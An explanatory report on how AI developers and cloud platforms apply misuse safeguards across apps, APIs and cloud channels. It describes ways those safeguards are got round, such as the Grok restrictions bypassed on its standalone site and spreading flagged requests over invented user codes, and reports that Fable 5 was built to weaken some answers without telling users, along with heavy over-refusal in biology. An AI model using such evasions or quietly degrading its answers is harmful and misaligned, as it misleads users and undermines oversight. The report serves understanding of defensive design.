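# Misuse safeguards in AI apps, direct APIs and third-party cloud platforms

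## Three ways to reach the same model

Misuse safeguards are the measures that AI companies take to keep people from doing harm with a model. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A person or a program sends the model a piece of text, called the prompt, and the model produces an answer. Misuse means deliberate harmful use by people, such as a fraudster having a model write scam messages, whether through their own account or a stolen one. It does not include wrong answers to honest users or harm that a model causes without anyone asking for it.

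People reach these models through three channels, which industry documents usually call deployment surfaces. Most people use a chat app. The developer, the company that trained the model, also sells access through its direct API, an application programming interface that other companies' software sends requests to. The third channel is a cloud platform, where another company offers the developer's model alongside its own computing services. The main cloud platforms are Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. According to *Covered Models*, a support page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 was available through the company's apps, its API and all three clouds as of November 2026.

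The customer is the organisation that buys API or cloud access, either for its own staff or to build a product. The end user is the person whose request reaches the model. In a chat app, the end user normally holds the account. With API or cloud access, the end user may have no dealings with the developer and may not know which model they are using.

### Following one request

Suppose a person pastes the code of a web server into a chat with Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, and asks it to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it to break in. The person might be a security tester working for the server's owner, or an attacker.

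In the chat app, the user has an account with Anthropic, which runs the model and keeps the conversation. Who at Anthropic can read it depends partly on the user's settings. According to the August 2026 version of Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, a small number of training staff have access to the chats of users who agreed to help improve the model, after Anthropic removes the link to the user's identity. Whatever the setting, Anthropic may also use conversations flagged by its safety classifiers to enforce its policies. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also gives a limited number of authorised staff access to chats, which it stores on its own systems and those of its service providers.

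The person would probably not get Fable's own answer, though. The system card for Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026), the technical report that accompanies the release, describes automated checks that react to cybersecurity topics. When one of these checks is triggered in the app, the request goes to an older, weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release), and a notice tells the user which model replied.

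The person could instead type the same words into a coding tool made by a software firm, which sends them to Anthropic's API. Anthropic still runs the model and receives the text, but the account belongs to the firm. The firm may know the person's name and payment details, while Anthropic knows the firm and, at most, a code the firm attaches to tell its users apart. Two companies can now see the text, and the model developer may keep its copy after the request ends. OpenAI, for example, says in its guide to API data that it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and that these may contain prompts and responses.

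The same check also has a different effect in the API, where Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a refusal with a category attached. The firm's programmers can then write their own code to retry with another model, or opt in to having Anthropic's servers do it. Depending on what the programmers choose, the end user may see a refusal, a weaker answer or just an error message.

In the third channel, the firm sends the request to Fable on Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The firm holds an AWS account, and AWS bills it. More importantly, AWS also runs the model. According to the June 2026 version of AWS's *Data protection*, after a developer delivers its model, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, one for each developer in each region. Developers cannot enter these accounts, so they have no access to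 the logs, prompts or answers.

As of November 2026, according to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer who wants Fable on Bedrock normally has to let AWS store prompts and answers and let AWS staff review them, because Anthropic makes that a condition of access. By contrast, in Microsoft Foundry and in a separate product described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, the customer buys through the cloud company but Anthropic operates the model.

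### One firm, two roles

One firm can be both a developer and a cloud provider. Google develops the Gemini models and also sells Anthropic's Claude. Gerstenhaber (2026) announced in *Claude Fable 5* on 9 June that Anthropic's newest model was available on Google Cloud. For the version of Claude that Google manages, Google sets the usage limits, bills customers and governs data handling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* in August 2026. Google Cloud also applies its abuse monitoring to Claude customers to enforce the terms of Anthropic, a competitor, and its authorised employees may look at prompts that the automated systems flag.

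Microsoft's role depends on which model the customer picks. It sells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, and Microsoft systems and personnel analyse the prompts and answers for signs of abuse. In *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft told customers in 2024 that OpenAI could not access their prompts. Microsoft also offers Claude through the same Azure account. According to the launch announcement, Anthropic operates that model and acts as data processor, the company that handles the customer's data on the customer's behalf. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that Microsoft's documentation also names Anthropic as the seller.

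Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* confirms that content flagged by Anthropic's safety systems goes to Anthropic for review, even when the model runs on Azure. A firm that switches from an OpenAI model to Claude in Foundry therefore changes which company may read its flagged text, although it still pays Microsoft.

### Four layers of defence

Developers use more than one safeguard against misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes work at several points in a model's lifecycle. To compare channels, this report groups that work into four layers.

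The developer first trains the model to refuse. Claude learns to decline requests for help with harmful illegal activity and to recognise attempts to produce malicious code or fraudulent content. This layer is limited because the model has little to go on beyond the conversation, and the tester and the burglar can send identical text. *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, AWS's guide for public-sector customers, warns that police analysts studying threats and moderators handling user reports can run into refusals too.

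The next safeguard is real-time classifiers, separate automated systems that check each request or answer as it passes. Anthropic builds them from Claude models, some with special training and some with only a set of instructions, and can run several at once, each looking for a different kind of harm. A classifier can trigger extra instructions that steer the model's reply, or it can stop the reply altogether. Fable 5 added the option of switching to another model. Speed and cost matter because the classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the fragments into which a model divides text). False alarms matter too. Anthropic admitted that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable 5 sooner, which means that some honest users had harmless requests flagged.

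Abuse monitoring means searching usage patterns and stored records for misuse over a longer period. Machines do most of this, though people sometimes do it too. Anthropic, for example, uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a system summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse across an account. This might detect an automated propaganda campaign even if each message passed every check on its own.

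The last layer is action against accounts. The company can warn the user, suspend access or close the account, and try to stop the same person from opening another.

### What travels with the model

The results of training are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so the copy inside AWS has the same learned tendency to refuse as the copy at Anthropic. But some safeguards are added outside the model. When tests of Fable 5 and its sister model showed worse replies in discussions of suicide and self-harm, and some weaknesses in child safety, Anthropic addressed most of these problems by changing its own app's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation there. Customers who send requests through the API write their own instructions, so a fix of this kind may protect only people using the app until the developer builds it into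 training.

Classifiers are separate from the model's weights, and Fable 5 shows how much can depend on them. Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms: Fable 5 for general use with the extra classifiers, and Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners without the relevant ones. On tests of skills such as writing exploits, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers kept routing the work to that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that the company did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Most of the difference between the public and restricted versions is software around the model, which someone has to run in every channel.

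Anthropic promises that its policies for the most capable models "follow the model" onto every cloud. A cloud provider can also add its own classifiers. In early June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described how the company's systems label a prompt or answer with a type of harm and a level of confidence, for both its own models and other developers'. It said AWS might share the resulting statistics with developers, but not the text.

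Monitoring depends on the channel far more, because it needs records and only the company that holds them can search them. Sometimes nobody holds them, because the provider has agreed to zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and answers once the model has processed the request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that staff cannot review the content either. OpenAI's automated systems still check each request individually, and Anthropic says its classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic from customers to whom it grants ZDR for Fable. But without stored records, neither company can compare today's requests with last week's.

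The promise has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material because the law requires it to report them. Some API features, such as uploaded files and saved conversations, need storage, and OpenAI warns that they may retain content even for a customer with ZDR.

Human review means that authorised staff read stored or flagged content. It is separate from retention, since a company can keep text that no employee is allowed to open. Bedrock has one setting that stores nothing, another that lets AWS keep text where a model requires it, and a third that also lets AWS staff read the text. According to AWS, a customer can allow storage without allowing staff to read the text, but then loses access to the models that require review, including Fable. For records that Anthropic holds, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that no employee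 can read them by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

These rules change quickly, so a statement about retention or review is of little use without its date. In the first days of June 2026, AWS was still telling Bedrock customers that its abuse detection involved no human review. Within the week, Fable 5 came out with a requirement for it.

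### Four questions for every channel

How well the layers work in a given channel depends on what the companies involved can see, whom they can identify, what they can stop, and which of them has to act. These abilities and duties are often split between companies. On Bedrock, AWS may hold the burglar's prompts, but it can trace them only to the software firm's account. According to the November 2026 version of its abuse-detection page, AWS may email the address on that account to ask about the activity, and may suspend access if the customer breaks the rules or does not answer. Suspension cuts off all of the firm's honest users along with the burglar.

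The firm is better placed to remove one user without affecting the rest, and the other companies push that duty towards it. AWS holds customers responsible for what their end users put in. OpenAI holds customers with ZDR responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. Anthropic suggests that customers set up their own human review system so that they can restrict or remove users with high violation rates. It also suggests that customers on Bedrock store prompts and answers in a private space for their own evaluation. If neither the customer nor the platform keeps records, the customer has nothing to review when a warning arrives.

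## The developer's own app

In its own app, a developer deals directly with users, with no software firm or cloud company in between. The developer writes the model's standing instructions, decides whether it can search the web or open files, runs the login system and keeps the chat history. If someone misuses the model, the developer can warn, throttle or ban that person without affecting other users.

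The app also brings in the users a developer knows least about. A business that buys API access normally has a billing account and a contract, while someone opening a free chat account may need little more than an email address and can open another after a ban. Most of these users are probably honest, but nobody vets them before their first message reaches the model, and they include children and people in serious distress.

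### Instructions that come with the app

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its apps. Their child safety rules forbid Claude from ever writing romantic or sexual content involving minors, or anything that helps an adult keep secrets with a child or cut the child off from trusted adults.

Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic tested how much the app's instructions matter by running the same tests through the API with no system prompt and again with the app's near-final instructions. Some tests were single requests, which covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Others were longer conversations in which an older Claude model played a persona, with goals and tactics written by the company's experts, and tried to steer the conversation towards harm. Anthropic left its production classifiers and monitoring out of both sets of runs, so the differences should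 come mainly from the instructions.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | Claude app |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests handled safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless single requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Child-safety conversations handled appropriately | 84% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations handled appropriately | 60% | 94% |

On single harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from about one in 19 to about one in 210, but the model refused about one harmless request in 300. The conversation tests have wide margins of error (14 points either way for the API result on self-harm, 7 for the app), but these are too small to explain the 34-point gap.

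The API figures probably make the model look worse than most customers would find it. Anthropic graded strictly. In one conversation about drugs, the model declined to name an injection dose but described how to inject more safely, and the graders flagged many answers of this kind. Many commercial products also add their own instructions, as Anthropic advises, so the API column shows what a customer who adds none might get. Anthropic was also testing its own product. An outsider could send the same prompts to both channels, but the production classifiers would be running in each, and the outsider could not easily separate their effect from that of the instructions.

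### From extra checks to bans

Because users log in, the developer can judge a person by more than one message. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works for violence in ChatGPT. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained reviewers then read it in context and consider the person's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or decide that the user should be banned. A ban may cover the person's other accounts, and OpenAI says it also takes steps to detect and stop new ones. Users can appeal. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies law enforcement. The document gives no figure for how many banned users come back, so it is hard to tell how well bans work against people with free accounts.

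OpenAI also has a milder measure. In late June 2026, an OpenAI help page described extra checks for some versions of its new model, GPT-5.6, in the API and in the coding agent Codex. When a check ran, the user would either get the answer late or see a message that the content could not be shown. The content of a request or answer could trigger a check, as could a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems flagged as risky. In the latter case, every request from the account to the affected models might be checked for a while, whatever its subject.

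OpenAI planned to link its products in the same way. Once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, activity in either Codex or ChatGPT could lead to checks in the other for anyone who used the same account in both. A security tester who had probed a server with Codex might then wait longer for ChatGPT to answer an unrelated question about a recipe. The checks would end once the account's recent activity no longer met OpenAI's criteria, but new risky requests could extend them, so OpenAI gave no fixed duration. When the option appeared, users could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that does not use these checks.

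By 31 July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* covered ChatGPT, Codex and the API but no longer included the cross-product wording about recent activity or checks on a whole account. OpenAI may have dropped the practice or only stopped describing it. Its earlier guide, *Cyber Safety*, had announced a plan to judge requests individually in most cases, which would fit the first explanation.

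OpenAI still treats some accounts differently, though. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), its next model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained this adjustable limit into the model itself. Neither document makes clear whether a flag a user receives in Codex still applies in ChatGPT.

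Account-level measures can catch an attack split into harmless-looking requests, but they also affect security professionals, whose work involves sending many suspicious-looking requests. The consequences can be wider on the API, because OpenAI may temporarily revoke a customer's access to a model when their suspicious traffic exceeds OpenAI's thresholds.

In its own app, a developer can also check with the user before a task continues. Alongside its misuse checks, OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for signs of Astra taking actions nobody authorised. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action and continue, whereas on the API the task stops.

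The records for such checks already exist, since consumer apps routinely store conversations. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' storage of prompts and answers for its most capable models. The rule affected the organisations that had arranged for zero data retention. It changed nothing for the Free, Pro and Max plans, because Anthropic already stored those users' conversations. A separate policy sets how long it keeps consumer chats.

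### People in distress and minors

A chat app has to protect some users from harming themselves. ChatGPT shows users in distress the crisis services in their area and encourages them to contact professionals or people they trust. In April 2026 OpenAI was also preparing a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, whom the company could notify if the user seemed to need support. A feature like this depends on the user's account, because a developer that receives the same messages through a customer's API connection normally has no contact details for anyone close to the user.

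Developers have taken different approaches to children. Anthropic admits only adults to the Claude app, but this age limit works only as well as the company can tell who is under 18. OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT, and in autumn 2025 it introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to their teenager's and change its settings, but not read the conversations. In rare cases, when OpenAI's systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may alert the parent by email, text message or push notification, sharing only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. OpenAI also builds age limits into the model's behaviour, and reported in September that Astra applied them more consistently than the previous model.

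On the API, most of this work falls to the customer. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* tells organisations that serve minors to take reasonable steps to keep content safe and suitable for their age. These steps may include content filters, monitoring with a way to escalate serious cases, and age checks where the law or the product requires them. OpenAI may audit these organisations, warn those that cannot show they comply, and suspend or end their access for serious or repeated failures. Anthropic also requires business customers that serve minors to add safeguards.

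OpenAI requires a customer to have zero data retention in place before sending it any personal data of children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent where that is different. This protects the children's privacy but leaves OpenAI with no history to search if an adult uses a children's product to groom someone, or if a child's messages grow more worrying from week to week. The customer is then the only company that can keep those records, and privacy law limits what it may keep.

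### Falling back to a weaker model

The app's switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 lets an honest person ask a sensitive question without being banned or refused. At launch, Anthropic applied the switch to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and suspected distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. OpenAI says it had already tried something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex by sending high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was weaker at cybersecurity. Both approaches still give honest users a useful answer while limiting attackers to the help an older model could give.

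The classifiers check the user's messages, the app's memory of the user, uploaded files, web search results and content from connected services. Anthropic therefore warns that material the user never typed can trigger a switch to the weaker model. The conversation then stays on that model until the user switches back. Anthropic has since extended the arrangement to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

Anthropic made the classifiers broad because it expected determined attackers. Its bug bounty offered outsiders rewards for finding weaknesses, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak (a method that gets round the safeguards for almost any request). But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short initial test.

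This breadth caused false positives for honest users. At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, but outside testers saw higher rates. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures can all be right, because the rate depends on what people ask about. Someone who uses Fable to plan holidays may never see a fallback, while a biology student could have seen one in almost every conversation.

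Anthropic drew more criticism for a safeguard that users could not see. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 June that the system card for Fable 5 described how the model would, without telling users, weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. AI researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic later amended the system card to make this a visible fallback too. Each visible notice also shows an attacker which wording set off the classifier, but when a safeguard is hidden, users have reason to doubt every weak answer, including those the safeguard did not affect.

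The biology safeguards took longer to fix. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and the results became a running joke. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quoted one observer who joked that the model still refused to explain how babies are made. Users also reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task.

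Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes the remedy. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People who want to understand a lab result or learn biology should now get an answer from Fable much more often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers need vetted access to do that work with Anthropic's strongest models.

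Some fallbacks are correct, so the 85% drop could partly reflect the classifier missing more dangerous requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use research (work that can serve both medicine and weapons), but the main text of the announcement includes no figure for this. The 85% also covers all of the company's products together, so it doesn't show whether people in the app gained as much as API customers did.

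In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5 and somewhat looser cybersecurity safeguards. A tester can now paste in a server's code and ask the model to find the flaw, but asking for a program that exploits it should still trigger the classifier. Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

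### Grok on X and in its own app

A developer's control over its apps helps only if the developer uses it in all of them. Elon Musk's company xAI offers its chatbot Grok inside the social network X and through a separate app and website. In the weeks around New Year 2026, people used Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and the public reaction forced xAI to act.

xAI first restricted Grok's image tools with a paywall on X. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that users there now got a message from Grok that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, which had been free up to a daily limit. People could still generate images in the standalone app without paying. According to TechSpot, the paywall on X blocked only requests that free users made in public replies to the Grok account. They could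 still edit images on X's desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in its mobile app.

Fortune (2026) noted that X holds the card details of paying users and could, in theory, identify them more easily than free users if they misused the feature. But experts, regulators and victims told the magazine that this did not solve the problem. A card number may help to trace someone, but only after they have made the picture.

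On 14 January, X announced broader restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). It also promised to block all users of the Grok account and Grok inside X from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where this is illegal. Matthews (2026) pointed out in *The Washington Times* that the announcement did not mention Grok's standalone site.

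The new limits did not work equally well in the two apps. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, told *Wired* that he could still make photorealistic nudity on Grok.com, including kinds that Grok on X would not produce. He could also upload a photo of a person and have Grok put them in a bikini. The limits on X also had gaps. On 15 January, staff at *The Verge* could still edit images there, and they put Musk in a bikini. These few attempts by journalists and one researcher don't show how often the safeguards failed, but they do show that a user refused on X could try again on Grok's own site. None of these reports includes a test of xAI's API, so it is unclear whether a customer's software could still produce the same pictures.

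## The direct API, where the end user is hidden

A company that buys direct API access receives a key, a secret string that its software attaches to every request. OpenAI or Anthropic uses the key to identify which account to charge and whose settings to apply, but can't tell whether the request came from an employee, one of thousands of people using the company's product, or someone who stole the key.

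The owner of an app with thousands of public users ran into this problem in 2024. OpenAI sent a warning about the app's use of the API, and the owner asked for advice in a forum post, *API Policy Violation Warning*. The app moderated some content, but the owner did not run every message through OpenAI's moderation tool because that added delay. Finding the cause, fixing it and releasing an update might take more than 14 days, and the owner feared losing the models they had customised on OpenAI's platform.

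API customers also write the model's standing instructions and may leave out protections that the developer's own app supplies, such as the guidance that improved Fable 5.1's handling of conversations about self-harm. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI offers customers a free moderation service to help fill this gap and advises them to make users register and log in. Linking the login to an existing Gmail or LinkedIn account may help, and asking for a credit card or ID reduces the risk further. Customers can also limit what the product does. For example, a shop's assistant that matches each question to an existing help article offers far fewer opportunities for misuse than one that writes new text.

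These are recommendations, and many have drawbacks for the customer. Moderation can slow the product down, and some people will leave when a site asks for their ID. Anthropic also depends on its customers. In *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API*, it admits that its own safety features "are not failsafe" and calls committed partners a second line of defence.

### OpenAI's rules for biology and cybersecurity

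OpenAI has one enforcement procedure for biology and chemistry and another for cybersecurity. Under the first, a customer usually has seven days to stop the risky requests before losing access. Under the second, the loss of access lasts seven days.

OpenAI introduced the biology and chemistry checks with GPT-5. Its classifiers sort requests by risk, and if an organisation repeatedly reaches the high thresholds, the API returns an error and OpenAI sends a warning email. If the requests continue past the deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the whole organisation's access to GPT-5. The current guide still refers to GPT-5 by name, but the procedure probably covers newer models too. The guide's code samples use GPT-6.1 Terra, and an earlier version, OpenAI's *Safety checks*, had the heading "Safety classifiers for GPT-5 and forward".

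OpenAI can also act against a single end user. The mildest measure is to delay the answer. Normally the API streams its output as the model produces it, so a dangerous instruction could reach the user before any check has finished. For a suspicious user, OpenAI may hold the stream back while it runs more checks, and the user sees nothing unless the answer passes. OpenAI suggests that customers add a loading spinner, so an honest user may think the app is slow.

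When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its policies, it blocks the user's safety identifier, a code the customer sends with each request to tell its end users apart. All later requests with that code return an error. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", which makes this step harsher than anything in the cybersecurity procedure.

The cybersecurity rules cover API models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous capabilities. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* rated GPT-5.6 Cyber High and GPT-6 Cyber Critical. When suspicious traffic passes OpenAI's thresholds and the customer sends no user identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the customer's whole organisation. If the customer does send them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and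 warnings.

| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the seven days | Usual time to stop before the organisation loses access | Length of the temporary loss of access |
| Action against one user | Delayed answers, then a block on the identifier | Temporary loss of access, after human review and warnings |
| Action against the organisation | Loss of access if risky requests continue after the warning | Temporary loss of access, especially without identifiers |
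| Way back | OpenAI cannot unblock an identifier | Access returns after the period, and support may restore it sooner |

OpenAI says it is still calibrating the cybersecurity checks and may sometimes flag legitimate research or defensive work, though it expects them to affect only a small part of the traffic. Approved security teams can get wider access through its Daybreak programme. OpenAI also says the API's safeguards differ from those in Codex, so a security firm that uses Codex internally and the API in its product can't assume that a request accepted in one will be accepted in the other.

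A customer who disagrees with OpenAI has different options depending on what happened. If a check repeatedly stops harmless requests, the customer can send support the request ID, the time and a short description of the task. OpenAI says an extra check does not by itself mean it has found a violation. A customer who loses access under the cybersecurity rules can ask support to restore it before the seven days end. For account warnings and closures, OpenAI puts an appeal link in the notification email and offers a separate form to people who can't open it. As of mid-November 2026, OpenAI asked people using the form to explain the account's activity and give the dates of any suspected break-in, and it did not guarantee that an appeal would restore a closed account.

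One company described a failed appeal in another forum post, *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*. It said it had used its account only for three small demonstrations on its website (a chat, a search and a recommendation feature) and suspected that someone had misused a leaked key. The post gives only the company's side. If the company was right about the key, the thief's requests would have reached OpenAI under the company's name, and the company would have needed its own records to show which requests it had not sent.

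### One user among 10,000

Safety identifiers are meant to keep one person's misuse from getting everyone else cut off. The customer sends a stable code for each end user with every request. OpenAI advises customers to create the code by hashing the person's username or email address, which means running it through a calculation that always gives the same result for the same input but is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then see, for example, that the same person sent 40 requests without learning who they are. According to OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier*, the identifier replaced an older field called "user". Another developer had recommended that field to the worried app owner in 2024.

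Suppose a study app for biology students has 10,000 end users who each send 20 requests a day, or 200,000 in total. Suppose also that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000, which produces about 20 false alarms a day. Then one user starts asking how to make a toxin and triggers another 20 flags. (All these numbers are invented, since OpenAI does not publish its thresholds.)

Without identifiers, OpenAI sees only that 40 flags came from one organisation. They could come from 40 people who each asked one borderline question or from one person who kept trying. If 40 is over the threshold, OpenAI emails the app's maker a warning. The maker usually has a week to find out who is responsible, which it can do only if it has kept a record of who sent each request. If it fails and the requests continue, all 10,000 users lose access to the model.

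With identifiers, OpenAI can tell which flags come from the same user. If the false alarms all fall on different people, 20 identifiers have one flag each and one has 20. OpenAI can delay that user's answers and then block the identifier without affecting the other 9,999 people. Customers can also have the warnings and deactivation notices for an identifier sent to their own investigation or support staff.

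The same calculation applies to a tool for security testers, but the penalties are different. Without identifiers, one attacker could cause every tester to lose access to the model for a week. Identifiers would let OpenAI remove only the attacker, after a member of its staff reviewed the case.

Identifiers also concentrate the harm from mistakes on one person. If the persistent biology user turns out to be a toxicology student preparing for an exam, OpenAI can't lift the block. The app's maker could give the student a new code, but OpenAI tells customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and it can't tell a wrongly blocked student with a new code from a returning attacker.

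### When the code is missing, shared or replaced

The scheme depends on an identifier that the customer supplies, which OpenAI recommends but does not require. Its guides don't give the share of customers who send identifiers or the number of blocked users who return under a different one, so it is hard to judge how much the scheme helps.

Even a customer who uses identifiers can leave gaps. OpenAI says identifiers do not carry over between its APIs or between sessions, so a product with a text chat, an image tool and a voice assistant has to send the same identifier separately for each. If its programmers forget the voice assistant, someone blocked in the text chat may be able to continue by speaking. For people who aren't logged in, OpenAI accepts a session identifier instead, which a visitor may be able to change by starting a new session.

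Several people may also share a code. If a school uses one login for a whole class, blocking one pupil cuts off every pupil's access to the model. If a programming error gave all users the same code, one block would cut off everyone using the product, and the customer might not notice the error until then.

Another weakness appears when the user's device connects directly to the developer. In *Feature request*, a post on Google's developer forum, the maker of a consumer app described users speaking to Gemini from their phones. The audio goes straight to Google, so the app's maker can't realistically check each sentence first. The maker complained that Google could isolate abuse only at the level of the whole project, so one bad user put the app's entire API key at risk. The maker wanted Google to build a user code into the temporary token that each phone receives, so that users couldn't fake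 the code.

OpenAI already has a method of this kind for its voice API. When the customer's server requests the temporary credential, it can include the identifier, which OpenAI then ties to that session. Because the server sets the identifier rather than the phone, this protects an honest customer from a user who tampers with the app.

But it does nothing about a dishonest customer. In the example above, a company set up for misuse could spread 40 harmful requests over 40 invented codes, which would look just like 40 scattered false alarms. OpenAI can still act against the organisation as a whole for repeated violations. To keep the same people from coming back under a new company name, OpenAI also needs some idea of who they are.

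### Checking the organisation

OpenAI began verifying API organisations in April 2025 because, it said, a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reported that verification required a government-issued ID, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the measure a "baby step". She pointed out that it verified organisations but not their individual users, and that criminals can hijack an approved account.

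By October 2026 the checks had become more thorough. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* distinguishes checks on a business from checks on a person, and some products require both. For a business, OpenAI may compare the legal name and registration number with official records and screen for compliance problems. A person needs an original physical ID and sometimes a selfie. Each person can now verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to blocked access.

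Verification controls access to particular products, models and features. An organisation that fails keeps the access it already had, and staff can't manually override the result. Verification makes it harder for a banned company to regain access to the most capable models, because it needs another willing person with another valid ID. Litan's two objections still apply, because a thief with a verified company's key gets the access the company was approved for, and so does a malicious user of the company's product.

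### Gateways between the customer and the developer

Some software firms reach models through a gateway, a service that gives them a single connection to many model developers. The firm's software uses the gateway's key, and the user code has to pass through the gateway company as well before it reaches OpenAI or Anthropic.

According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, the gateway never forwards the firm's original code. It uses the code to create its own hashed identifier, which it sends to developers that require one. If the firm sends no code, all requests from its account carry the same identifier, so a block that one person triggers can affect every user of the product. Because of the extra hashing, OpenAI probably receives a different code for the same person through OpenRouter than through the firm's direct connection, so a block on one route might not work on the other.

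OpenRouter also lets organisations register their end users and later deactivate them. Deactivating a user changes only the registration's status and does not stop that user's requests, so the organisation still has to block the person in its own product.

Vercel, another gateway, forwards the code in whichever field the receiving company uses. As of September 2026, Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as recipients. Vercel also sends the code when OpenAI's models run on Azure or Bedrock, and when Anthropic's models run on Google's or Amazon's cloud. If one provider fails and Vercel switches to another, the second provider receives the same code. However, Vercel does not describe providers sharing blocks on users, so the second provider may not know that the first had refused this user.

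Long identifiers can also cause problems. OpenAI's image API accepts up to 128 characters, whereas Vercel allows 64 and, in one of its request formats, cuts off the rest. If a firm starts every identifier with a long company name and puts the part unique to each user at the end, cutting it off could make two users look like the same person.

### What OpenAI records, and for whom

OpenAI usually keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but it can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to prevent harm. The logs may include its classifiers' results as well as prompts and responses, so a reviewer can check those results against the text.

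Customers who need more privacy can apply for one of two controls. One, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps customers' content out of the abuse-monitoring logs (with rare exceptions for images and files) but leaves the rest of the service unchanged. Developers can still have OpenAI save a response so that the user can continue the conversation later, and the saved text stays out of those logs.

Zero data retention (ZDR) keeps content out of the same logs and also turns off storage in the main text APIs, so OpenAI ignores any instruction from the customer's software to save a response. Customers can choose a setting for each project, so a hospital could use ZDR for a tool that handles patient records and keep the normal logs for its marketing department.

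Customers with Modified Abuse Monitoring take on the same responsibility for their users as those with ZDR. Under a clause called Safety Retention, OpenAI can withdraw either control from a particular customer for certain models after giving written notice. A newer option, Private Safety Processing, combines ZDR with automated monitoring and storage that the customer controls.

Some customers have to give up normal logging because of where they want their data stored. Storing data in countries such as Japan, Canada or Australia requires either Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR. A Japanese bank that only wants its data to stay in the country therefore leaves OpenAI with less material for investigating misuse. For Europe, OpenAI accepts some arrangements that let it retain certain content. OpenAI also keeps no abuse-monitoring records for its speech transcription service, even for ordinary customers.

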